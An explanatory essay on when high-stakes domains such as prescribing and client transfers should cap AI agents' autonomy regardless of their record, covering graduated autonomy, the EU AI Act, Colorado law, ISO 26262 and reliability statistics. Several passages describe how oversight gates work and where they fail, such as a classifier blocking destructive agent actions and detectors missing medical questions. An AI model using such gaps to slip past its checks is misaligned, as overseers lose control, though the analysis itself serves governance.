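# When high-stakes domains should limit AI systems whatever their record elsewhere

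## Earned trust and the question of high-stakes domains

In AI governance, earned trust is permission to act with less human supervision, which an organisation gives a system because of its track record. That record is the logged history of the system's actions and their outcomes in a stated setting. A company might let a customer-service program send replies without review once its first ten thousand have needed few corrections. It is harder to decide whether that record also counts when the company wants to use the program for work in which a mistake could lose a client's savings or harm a patient's health, or whether such work needs its own limits that no record from elsewhere can lift.

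### Agents and approval

Most of the systems in question are AI agents, which OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". There is no settled definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), but most current agents have the same basic parts. A language model works out what to do next, instructions describe the job, and tools let the model make changes in outside software. An agent with a payment tool, for example, can send a refund, not just draft a letter promising one as a chatbot can. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) describes the working cycle as a loop in which the agent takes in the state of its surroundings, reasons about it, acts, stores the result and starts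 again, so an early mistake can lead to later ones.

Suppose a company does office work for other businesses, using an AI agent that answers customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. One client, a wealth adviser, then asks for the agent to move money between the accounts of the adviser's own clients. Another, a clinic, wants it to renew repeat prescriptions, which Utah has let AI systems try in pilot schemes. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) lists both transferring funds and filing prescriptions among the actions where an agent's mistake can mean financial loss or physical harm. The agent would keep the same language model, and only its tools and instructions would change.

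The company can have an employee review refunds before they go out, afterwards, or not at all. Under prior review, often called "human in the loop", each refund waits in a queue until an employee approves it. This stops a mistaken refund if the employee notices the mistake, but it takes up the employee's time and makes the customer wait. Under later review, refunds go out at once, and an employee checks all or a sample of them at the end of the week. With no review, nobody checks a refund unless a customer complains.

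For refunds, later review is usually good enough, since the company can ask for the money back or absorb the loss. But if a wrong prescription is reviewed at the end of the week, the patient may already have taken the pills. The value of later review therefore depends on whether anyone can undo the action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with two industrial cases. A programming agent's change to stored code is reversible because the earlier version is still there, while commands that an agent sends to a running chemical process are irreversible.

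A second program can also do the checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated classifier in the company's programming agent that checks each action in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. This may be a good control, but it is not prior review in the sense used here, because no person approves the action before it takes effect.

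A system's autonomy level is how much it may do before a person must approve, ranging from only giving advice to acting without review. Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work through the car industry's levels of driving automation. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. With an employee as approver, the office agent would handle ordinary refunds alone and stop only when it was stuck or had reached a consequential step. With an employee as observer, it would never stop to ask, and the employee could only read the log and press an emergency switch. IMDA has a four-step version of the scale, and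 notes that someone may still audit the agent's actions afterwards at the top step. Level numbers mean little without the name of the scale. For example, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out two scales, and "collaborator" is level 3 on one and level 2 on the other.

Autonomy also differs from the range of things an agent can do, which IMDA calls its action-space. Connecting the office agent to the clinic's prescribing software enlarges that range, but whether a clinician must approve each renewal is a separate decision.

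Zheng and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil rate an agent twice, once for what it is technically able to do and once for what the organisation permits. The permission rating cannot exceed the capability rating. Within that limit, the organisation picks a level by considering how much damage a failure could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and who would answer for it. They expect most real applications to stay in the lower three of their five levels, where a person does the work, makes decisions with the agent's advice, or supervises what the agent does. They compare an agent that is permitted to do less than it can to an employee who is able to do a job alone but must still get a signature first.

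The comparison is limited because a bank clerk with signing authority has a career and a reputation to lose, while *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents face no such penalties. Only an agent's design, or controls that people place around it, can keep it within bounds.

### How a record turns into permission

Many organisations loosen supervision informally as confidence grows. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's study of its own programming agent, wrote that new users automatically approved every action in about 20 percent of sessions and gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Not all of that increase is earned trust, because experienced users also set more ambitious tasks and the product improved during the period.

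Weber and Taneja (2026) set out a formal version in *The Digital Apprentice*. Their agent has a separate autonomy level for each skill, and moves from drafts that a person must approve to independent action only when several conditions hold. The central measure is the correction rate, the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct. Suppose the office agent issues refunds in batches of 500, and employees correct 30 refunds in one batch, then 22, 14 and 6 in the next three. The correction rate has fallen from 6 percent to 1.2 percent. Promotion requires the latest rate to be lower than the rate three batches earlier and no higher than a fixed ceiling, so with a ceiling of 2 percent the agent passes both tests. If the company has a validated quality scorer, enough of the latest outputs must also meet its threshold. Finally, a person must authorise the promotion, and the system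 records that authorisation.

Demotion needs no such signature. If the correction rate exceeds a set threshold, or if new requests look too unlike the earlier ones, the agent drops back automatically and has to qualify again. Moving a system up and down in steps like this is called graduated autonomy, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as autonomy "earned rather than granted by default".

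Such a record is only as reliable as the corrections in it. Weber and Taneja concede that a low correction rate can mean that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend occasionally planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

### When the work changes

Suppose that after a year the office agent has issued 40,000 refunds, of which employees corrected 1 in 200, and it now issues refunds without prior review. The manager who receives the requests from the adviser and the clinic has a long record of the agent's work on refunds, but none of its work on transfers or renewals.

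A domain here is a class of actions that fall under the same rules and can do similar kinds of harm. Refunds, transfers of client money and prescription renewals are three separate domains. A domain is narrower than an industry. Telling a patient when the clinic opens and renewing that patient's blood-pressure tablets both happen in healthcare, but a mistake about opening hours wastes a trip, while a mistake in the renewal could harm the patient's health.

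Treating the refund record as evidence about renewals would be trust transfer. Weber and Taneja's scheme rules this out, since the agent starts every skill at the lowest level, where it only observes. Feng and colleagues reach a similar result by proposing that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate, given its technical make-up and working environment. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then apply to renew it, though renewal after a minor change might be quick. Under that plan, the office agent's certificate for refunds would lapse the day the company connected the agent to the prescribing software.

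The clinic may also have its own rules. If it requires a clinician to approve every renewal, that rule applies regardless of the trust the agent has earned by issuing refunds. A domain rule that prevails over earned trust in this way is an override. An override that sets the highest autonomy level available in the domain, as the clinic's does, is an autonomy cap. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly calls for handling permissions differently in low-stakes and high-stakes domains, with mandatory human approval where appropriate. That leaves open what, if anything, could lift the approval requirement, and domain rules differ on this.

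### Three kinds of domain rule

A *risk threshold* is the highest rate of harmful error at which a domain allows a stated level of autonomy. The clinic might decide that the agent may renew prescriptions without prior review if fewer than 1 renewal in 10,000 (an invented figure) would harm a patient. Until someone shows that the agent meets this threshold, a clinician approves each renewal. The agent can gain permission through enough evidence of the right kind, and can lose it if there is evidence that its performance has declined.

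A *reserved act* is one that only a human may decide, however good the system's record. For example, a clinic might let only its doctors decide whether to start a patient on a new drug. An AI agent that had renewed a million prescriptions there without an error would not be allowed to make that decision. It could still gather the patient's history or draft the prescription, because the rule reserves only the decision.

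An *exposure limit* is a cap on the loss a system can cause, and it is the same for every system. The wealth adviser's bank might refuse to let any automated system move more than $20,000 of client money in a day. That cap would apply equally to an agent installed that morning and one that had worked for ten years without a fault, and either might act without review below it. The cap limits the damage if trust in an agent turns out to be misplaced, and it does so without anyone having to decide how much to trust the agent.

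These rules are easy to confuse, partly because the same words can describe any of them. IMDA gives the example of an agent that needs human approval for payments above a predefined amount. This is a rule about prior review. It can be mistaken for an exposure limit, but it doesn't cap the total loss. If the threshold is $1,000, a faulty agent that makes 300 payments of $900 overnight moves $270,000 without any approval. A daily limit of $20,000 would stop it after 22 payments.

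IMDA reports a harder case from the software company Dayos. Before its agent for internal IT requests went live, Dayos scored every type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now resolves about 60 percent of requests by itself, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30 percent, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which includes security changes. Dayos intends to reconsider some of these excluded requests as safeguards improve and are shown to work in real use, so the bar is closer to a risk threshold than to a list of reserved acts, though nobody has yet written down the number.

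Anthropic's programming agent has a rule that comes closer to reserving an act to a person. The automated check in its automatic mode is designed never to approve certain actions, including sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants this done must run the command personally or leave the automatic mode. Because the agent may be able to take the action once the user leaves that mode, the rule limits what the check may approve but does not fully reserve the act to a person.

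A demand for "strict controls regardless of track record" can therefore mean three things, and each needs a separate answer. If it means a risk threshold, "regardless" can only refer to records from elsewhere. The 40,000 refunds do not qualify the agent to handle renewals, but a sufficient record of renewals would. If it means reserving an act to humans, "regardless" covers even a perfect record in the same domain. If it means an exposure limit, the limit applies whatever the record. The adviser could consistently want a daily ceiling on transfers, accept that the agent's permission to make them without approval should depend on evidence, and see no reason to reserve any transfer to a human.

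Some argue that people should relax their controls over an agent as it proves reliable, in high-stakes domains as elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues recommend this, and OpenAI implies it when it advises human oversight of large refunds and payments "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". Others argue that some controls in those domains should stay fixed however good the agent's record becomes.

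## How high-stakes domains are marked off

Both sides of this argument need a way to tell which actions belong to a high-stakes domain. Lawmakers, engineers and companies define these domains by sector, use, action, amount, or the features of the possible harm. Each method misclassifies some systems, such as a pharmacy's appointment scheduler that books flu jabs and blood-pressure checks, or a general chatbot that somebody asks how much of a drug to take.

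### Ways to draw the line

The easiest rule to state treats a whole sector as high-stakes, but it can cover low-risk systems and miss dangerous ones. If the sector is medicine, the rule covers a pharmacy's AI scheduler, whose usual mistake is a double booking. It misses a chatbot sold as a general assistant, even though a wrong answer from the chatbot could poison someone.

High-stakes domains can be defined by use, such as deciding who gets credit, rather than by sector. This works better for a tool that schedules medical appointments, because booking an appointment is not treatment. The difficulty is deciding whose description of the use counts. A chatbot's maker can truthfully call it a writing assistant while a user relies on it for advice about medicines.

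Software can enforce a limit on a specific action. If a clinic sends all its prescriptions through one tool, a program can hold every call to that tool until a clinician approves it. This check doesn't cover a chatbot that gives advice about medication, because the chatbot only writes text and the reader takes the tablets. A list of dangerous actions also misses harm that builds up from individually harmless steps. For example, a scheduler that only books appointments may keep postponing a patient's blood test, and the patient may spend months on the wrong dose.

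Limits based on amount work fairly well for money, although an agent can stay under them by making many small payments. Other domains rarely have a common unit. A 500-milligram limit on drugs, for instance, would allow one ordinary tablet of paracetamol but also enough fentanyl to kill many people. The scheduler's bookings have no amount to measure.

The remaining method is to consider the features of the harm: how severe it is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects, and whether they consented to the risk. This gives sensible answers for both programs, because most booking errors are mild and easy to fix, while a wrong dose may be severe and hard to reverse. Consent also separates cases that the other methods treat alike. An adult who asks a chatbot about her own tablets has accepted some of the risk, but a child whose parent asks has not. The drawback is that someone must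 predict the harm, and careful people will disagree. A programmer also can't attach a rule to "severity" as easily as to a prescribing tool. A common compromise is to use these features to decide which uses go on a list, and then to apply the list.

### The EU AI Act, step by step

The European Union's AI Act is the fullest legal example of this approach. It sorts uses of AI into risk tiers, and uses in the same tier carry the same duties because lawmakers judge their possible harms to be similar. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the articles with the July 2026 changes marked.

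The top tier is the list of banned practices in Article 5, which include exploiting people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in harmful ways, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping, and inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. These bans apply however accurate the system is, so a company can't escape the ban on inferring employees' emotions by proving that its system reads them correctly. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for purposes such as searching for an abducted person. A judge or independent authority must authorise each use in advance, although in urgent cases the police may start first if they request authorisation within 24 hours. Even with authorisation, nobody may make a decision that harms a person's legal position based on the system's output alone, which comes close to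 making that decision a reserved act.

Article 6 sets out two routes into the next tier, the high-risk class. The product route covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those for medical devices and machinery. It applies only if those laws also require an outside body to assess the product. The 2026 amendments narrowed the route by excluding components that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

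The listed-use route covers the uses named in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that only the specific uses listed within each area count. Under essential services, for example, the list includes judging a person's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance.

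The Commission can add a use to the list only if it finds that the use poses at least as much risk as those already there. Article 7 sets eleven criteria for this, including the intensity of the harm, the number of people it could reach, how vulnerable they are, and how easily someone could correct the outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Commission must also consider whether people can realistically opt out, though no criterion covers consent as such.

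Moving a client's savings between accounts is not a listed use, so the office agent could make very large transfers for the wealth adviser without entering the high-risk class. The list covers scoring an individual for a €2,000 loan but not scoring a company for a €2 million loan. Medicine has no area of its own on the list. An agent that renews prescriptions would be high-risk mainly if medical device law covered it and required an outside assessment. The pharmacy's scheduler is outside both routes, at least while it only books appointments. These results are less surprising given that the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, rather than to prevent financial losses in general.

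Article 6(3) then lets some listed systems out again. A provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, can claim the exemption if the system poses no significant risk and meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them;
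- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

Freshfields, a law firm, cites converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. A program that copied details from loan applications into a spreadsheet might therefore qualify for the exemption, but it would not if it also ranked the applicants. Any listed system that profiles individuals stays in the class regardless. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the Commission interprets the four conditions narrowly in its draft.

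None of the four conditions concerns how well the system has performed. On the listed-use route, the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant". The provider must settle that purpose before the system goes on sale, when there is no record of real use. A credit-scoring system with ten years of accurate scores is therefore in the same class as one released yesterday. Adding a human approver doesn't change a system's class either.

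Evidence from use can still change the rules for a whole class of systems. The Commission may remove a use from the list if that use no longer poses significant risks, and may add exemptions where it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems are safe. But either change would benefit every system with the same use or task, including those with no record.

Classifying a system as high-risk does not cap its autonomy, however. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers. The measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Article 14 does not generally require a person to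 approve every action, so a high-risk system might lawfully act first and be reviewed later. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work. The Act therefore classifies systems without regard to their record, but mostly leaves open whether review comes before or after they act.

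As of early December 2026, most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council law that amended the Act, attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The National Law Review reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses were due to start. The law firm COBALT notes that transparency duties under Article 50 kept their August start date.

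| Part of the Act | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | February 2025 | In force |
| Bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | Added in 2026 | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Article 50 transparency duties, in general | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| High-risk duties, listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

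The Commission published its guidelines as a non-binding draft and took comments until 23 July 2026. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Colorado's consequential decisions

Colorado defines high-stakes domains by the decisions made about people. Its first AI Act, passed in 2024, would have regulated "high-risk" systems, but Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the original was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the original, told CBS News (2026) that it "was pretty aggressive".

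Colorado's new AI law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer. Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026) gives examples of the areas covered: health care, education, jobs, housing, insurance, lending and other financial services, and essential government services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge from the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). As of early December 2026, neither the new law nor the one it replaced is in force.

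The EU test depends mainly on what the provider intended the system for, while Colorado's depends on how the output affected a particular decision. If a landlord pasted tenants' applications into a general chatbot and followed its ranking, the ranking would have influenced who got the flat even if the chatbot's maker never intended that use. Colorado's test is therefore better at catching improvised uses, but harder to apply in advance, because nobody knows how much an output will influence a decision until someone makes that decision. The dose question probably falls outside Colorado's test, because no company is deciding anything about the person who asks.

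The protections also differ. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, says that people who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. It also says that many of the industries likely to use the technology are exempt and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Reconsideration happens after the decision, so it suits a refused loan, which the lender can still grant, better than a wrong dose that a patient has already taken.

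### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car engineers have a more mechanical way to classify harm. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, deals with what happens when a car's electronics or software malfunction. Engineers take each hazard in a stated driving situation and give it three ratings:

- *severity*, from S1 for light or moderate injuries to S3 for injuries likely to be fatal;
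- *exposure*, from E1 for a situation that drivers hardly ever meet to E4 for one they meet all the time;
- *controllability*, from C1 if nearly every driver could avoid the harm to C3 if many could not.

A lookup table turns the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which sets how rigorously the manufacturer must design and test the relevant parts. For these ratings, the table gives the same result as adding the numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level. A total of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. With 6 or less, ordinary quality management is enough.

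Suppose a fault disables the brakes on all four wheels in normal traffic. Someone could easily die (S3), drivers need their brakes on every trip (E4), and few could stop safely without them (C3). The total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is ASIL D. If the fault disables only the rear brakes, the driver can still slow down with the front ones. Controllability improves to C2, the total falls to 9, and the hazard is ASIL C.

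Exposure means how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault occurs. Here too, a good record doesn't change the classification, so a manufacturer whose brakes have never failed must still classify total brake loss as D.

Under the car method, controllability can lower the hazard level if a driver is able to step in, while the EU's classification ignores human intervention. Applied to prescription renewals, the car method would rate the agent as less hazardous if a pharmacist checked every packet before handing it over. That is reasonable if the pharmacist catches errors. If the check is mostly a formality, the method lowers the requirements without any gain in safety, and the EU's approach looks wiser.

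ASIL doesn't rate how many vehicles share a fault, so it would also need an extra rating to suit AI agents. The worst hazards it covers are roughly those of one loaded passenger van, while an agent that serves ten thousand clinics can make the same mistake in all of them at once.

Engineers may also split one demanding requirement between redundant parts. Two headlights built to level A can together meet level B if no single cause would make both fail. This would be hard to argue for two AI agents that check each other but run on the same language model, since one gap in the model's knowledge could make both fail. The European Commission treats linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, so that providers can't avoid the high-risk class by dividing the work into pieces that look harmless on their own.

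### When one task crosses the line

All of these methods work best when a system does one kind of job, but a general-purpose agent can change domains within a single message. Suppose the pharmacy uses the office agent for bookings and refunds, and a customer writes to move Thursday's blood test and return a faulty thermometer. She also says she has missed two of her heart tablets and asks whether to take three tonight. The agent needs no new tool to answer that question, and it could endanger her just by replying "yes".

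EU law largely settles in advance who is responsible when an AI system is put to a high-risk use. If a provider presents a system as good for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't help if the advertising promotes the same uses. A company that repurposes somebody else's system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. But Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that reasonably foreseeable misuse "does not, in itself, form part of" the intended purpose. A provider that clearly and consistently excludes medical uses may therefore keep its chatbot out of the high-risk class, even though it can predict that people will ask about doses.

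These rules settle who is responsible when the agent crosses into medicine, but someone or something still has to notice that the email is medical. A gate on the prescribing tool would miss it, because the agent never calls that tool. The agent has read the whole conversation, so it could be instructed to recognise medical questions and hand them over. But then the restricted system decides when the restriction applies, and an agent that misunderstands the question may also fail to see that it is medical. A separate classifier that reads each message and draft reply avoids some of this conflict, but it makes mistakes of its own. The customer is the least reliable at recognising a medical question, since she asked because she didn't know the answer.

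The EU's newest bans offer a partial model for a legal duty to detect when use crosses into a high-stakes domain. They cover systems built to make intimate images of people without their consent, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and reproducibly make such images. The European Parliament and Council of the EU give "runtime prompt guardrails" and content classification as examples of safeguards. A similar rule for drug doses would hold a provider responsible for questions it could foresee, however it labeled its system. The rule would also cover many general chatbots, which may be one reason to limit this approach to a few grave harms.

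Any detector will miss some high-stakes messages and flag some ordinary ones, and when high-stakes messages are rare, the false alarms can outnumber the real cases. In an invented example, the agent receives 100,000 messages a month, of which 200 contain a question about medication. A classifier catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It sends the pharmacist 190 real questions and 1,996 false alarms, and leaves 10 real questions for the agent to answer alone. At three minutes each, the false alarms take up about 100 hours of the pharmacist's month.

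The checks may still be worth their cost. Let *c* be the cost of a check and *L* the expected loss if the agent answers a medical question alone. If the pharmacist reliably prevents that loss, a check is worthwhile whenever the probability that a message is medical exceeds *c*/*L*. If a check costs $3 and the expected loss is $3,000, the cut-off is 1 in 1,000, so the pharmacy should accept many false alarms. If the expected loss were only $30, the cut-off would be 1 in 10.

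Overclassification can hurt patients too. A customer who waits until morning for an answer about tonight's tablets may guess, and a small pharmacy that had to treat its scheduler like a medical device might go back to an answering machine. Still, the pharmacy pays for most of the unnecessary checks, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed question. A company that sets its own detector therefore has a reason to make it flag too few questions, unless it expects to be held liable. The same problem arises under the AI Act, where the provider first classifies its own system and a public authority supervises that assessment.

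## How a risk threshold is set and how much evidence can meet it

The pharmacy's cut-off of *c*/*L* assumed that the pharmacist always prevents the loss. Real reviewers miss some errors, and a clinic has to allow for that when it decides how reliable an agent must be to renew prescriptions without prior review.

### The break-even error rate

Let *p* be the chance that an unreviewed action does harm, and *L* the loss when it does. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one action, including the cost of the delay, and *d* the share of harmful errors that reviewers catch. A review then prevents an expected loss of *p* × *d* × *L*. It pays for itself when that amount exceeds *c*, so the break-even error rate, written *p*\*, is

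*p*\* = *c*/(*dL*)

The agent should wait for approval before acting if its error rate is above *p*\*. Below that rate, the burden of review outweighs the losses it prevents.

Two invented cases show how widely thresholds can differ. Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of harmful errors in both. A wrong refund costs $50 and a review costs $2, so the threshold is 2/(0.8 × 50), or 5 percent. A harmful prescription error costs $1 million and a review costs $10, so the threshold is 10/(0.8 × 1,000,000), or 1.25 in 100,000. At that error rate, an unreviewed prescription renewal carries an expected loss of $12.50. With review, the clinic pays $10 and still expects to lose $2.50 through errors the reviewer misses, for the same total of $12.50.

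The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The same formula would give the clinic's earlier figure of 1 in 10,000 if a harmful error cost $125,000 instead of $1 million.

The effect of *d* is less intuitive, because worse reviewers raise the threshold. If reviewers caught only 20 percent of errors, the threshold would rise to 5 in 100,000, and the agent would qualify for more freedom. The arithmetic is correct, since reviews that catch few errors have little value. But the formula only compares reviewing the agent with not reviewing it. A clinic with poor reviewers could also train them or keep the agent out of prescribing.

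### What the formula leaves out

Like the pharmacy with its message detector, the clinic bears only part of the harm it is guarding against. If lawsuits and insurance premiums pass only a tenth of the loss back to the clinic, its break-even rate is 1.25 in 10,000, ten times what it would be if the clinic bore the whole loss. This is a reason for a regulator to set the threshold, or for the law to make the clinic liable for all the harm.

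The formula also treats a 1 in 80,000 chance of losing $1 million as no worse than a certain loss of $12.50. A large insurer can reason that way, but a small clinic that one lawsuit would close probably can't. If the clinic counted catastrophic losses at three times their dollar value, its threshold would fall to 1 in 240,000. People also disagree about whether any dollar figure can represent an irreversible harm such as a patient's death.

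An average also hides mistakes that every copy of a model makes at once. If copies at a thousand clinics wrongly renewed prescriptions for a newly approved drug on the same morning, the average harm per renewal could still be below the threshold.

Even without such clusters, a rate that looks tiny for one action can add up to a lot of harm. At 1.25 in 100,000, a health system with ten million renewals a year would harm 125 patients a year. In aviation, the risk across a whole fleet can justify a much stricter limit. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. If one such system failed at exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one catastrophic failure from it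 over 30 years, and each aircraft has many other systems.

### Counting clean cases

Once the clinic has a threshold, it needs evidence that the agent meets it. Suppose the agent's true rate of harmful error is *p* and renewals are independent. The chance of *n* renewals without a harmful error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* makes a long clean run unlikely, so the clinic can find the value of *p* that would give the run it has seen only a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

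Under the *rule of three*, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent cases with no failure. Meeting the refund threshold of 5 percent therefore takes about 60 cases without a failure, while meeting the prescription threshold takes about 240,000. A company might handle 60 refund cases in a day, but a clinic with 200 renewals a day would need more than three years to reach 240,000.

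The 95 percent means that an agent at or above the threshold would pass the test at most one time in twenty, which is different from a 95 percent chance that this agent is safe.

With one harmful error, the upper bound is about 4.7/*n*, so one error in 240,000 renewals gives a bound of 2 in 100,000, which is above the threshold. To meet the threshold, the agent would need about 380,000 renewals with only that one error, or about 504,000 with two. The clinic should also fix the length of the test in advance. If it plans for 240,000 renewals and extends the test to 380,000 after a failure, the chance of passing for an agent whose error rate is exactly at the threshold rises from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent.

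Agents that are safer than the clinic requires often fail this test too. An agent that errs at half the permitted rate would make an average of 1.5 harmful errors in 240,000 renewals and have only a 22 percent chance of making none. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, an agent would need an error rate about one-thirteenth of the permitted rate.

Putting the threshold into the rule of three gives the number of clean cases needed, 3*dL*/*c*, which grows in proportion to the loss. If a person reviews every action during the test, the reviews cost about 3*dL* in total, whatever the price of each one. That is $120 for refunds and $2.4 million for prescriptions, although the reviews also prevent some harm.

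A record of trivial errors can also give no sign of severe ones. For example, an agent might make a $20 mistake once in 1,000 renewals and a $1 million mistake once in 100,000. The small mistakes would cost an average of 2 cents per renewal and the large ones $10. In 5,000 renewals, a manager would expect to see about five small mistakes and would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no large one. The manager could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the agent's errors are cheap.

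All these figures assume that somebody learns how each test case turned out and that the test cases resemble the future work. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of harmful errors will also miss some during the test. If the clinic has no other way to find those errors, it needs 300,000 clean cases instead of 240,000. Many renewals of the same ten common drugs may be little evidence about how the system handles an eleventh. The office agent's 40,000 refunds are weaker evidence than 40,000 flawless prescription renewals, and even those renewals would give an upper bound of 7.5 in 100,000, six times the threshold.

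### Software that must almost never fail

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system whose chance of failure had to be no more than one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they calculated that testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average, and that testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Even then, one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

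One way to avoid so much testing is to extrapolate. The failure rate falls as programmers find and fix bugs, and a *reliability growth model* fits a curve to that decline and extends it. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. By the fitted curve, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

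Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves much more slowly as testing continues because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and programmers fix them first, leaving the rare ones. Testers had run one command and control system for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure when that estimate was 289, and for 70 times the estimate when it reached 1,054.

Littlewood and Strigini also used Bayesian reasoning, which updates an initial belief as evidence arrives, to ask what a failure-free period shows about future reliability. For an observer who starts with no useful information, the chance that a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). When the two periods are equal, the chance is one half. For the clinic, 240,000 error-free renewals and no other information would justify only even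 odds that the next 240,000 will be error-free. An observer who starts out confident can end up more confident than that. But Littlewood and Strigini show that if someone wants a median time to failure of a million hours and tests for only a thousand, nearly all of the final confidence must come from what that person believed before the test.

These results have influenced engineering practice. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

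The clinic is in a better position than an aircraft maker because 240,000 renewals is a large but not unrealistic number. Its agent may also fit an exception that Butler and Finelli identified for software that receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system handles one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the one-in-a-billion standard takes about 1.3 years. If the system handles one input a month, testing takes 16 days. A model could likewise process years of old renewal requests in a few days. But as Butler and Finelli also point out, someone has to judge whether each answer is right. If that takes a clinician, checking 240,000 test answers is about as much work as checking 240,000 live ones. Comparing the answers with what clinicians decided at the time takes less work, but it assumes those decisions were correct.

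### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful test of these limits because their developers eventually collected a very large driving record. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, used the average human driver as the threshold. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. The report also considers how far the fleet would have to drive if some failures did occur.

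| What the test should show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Failure rate to within 20 percent, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
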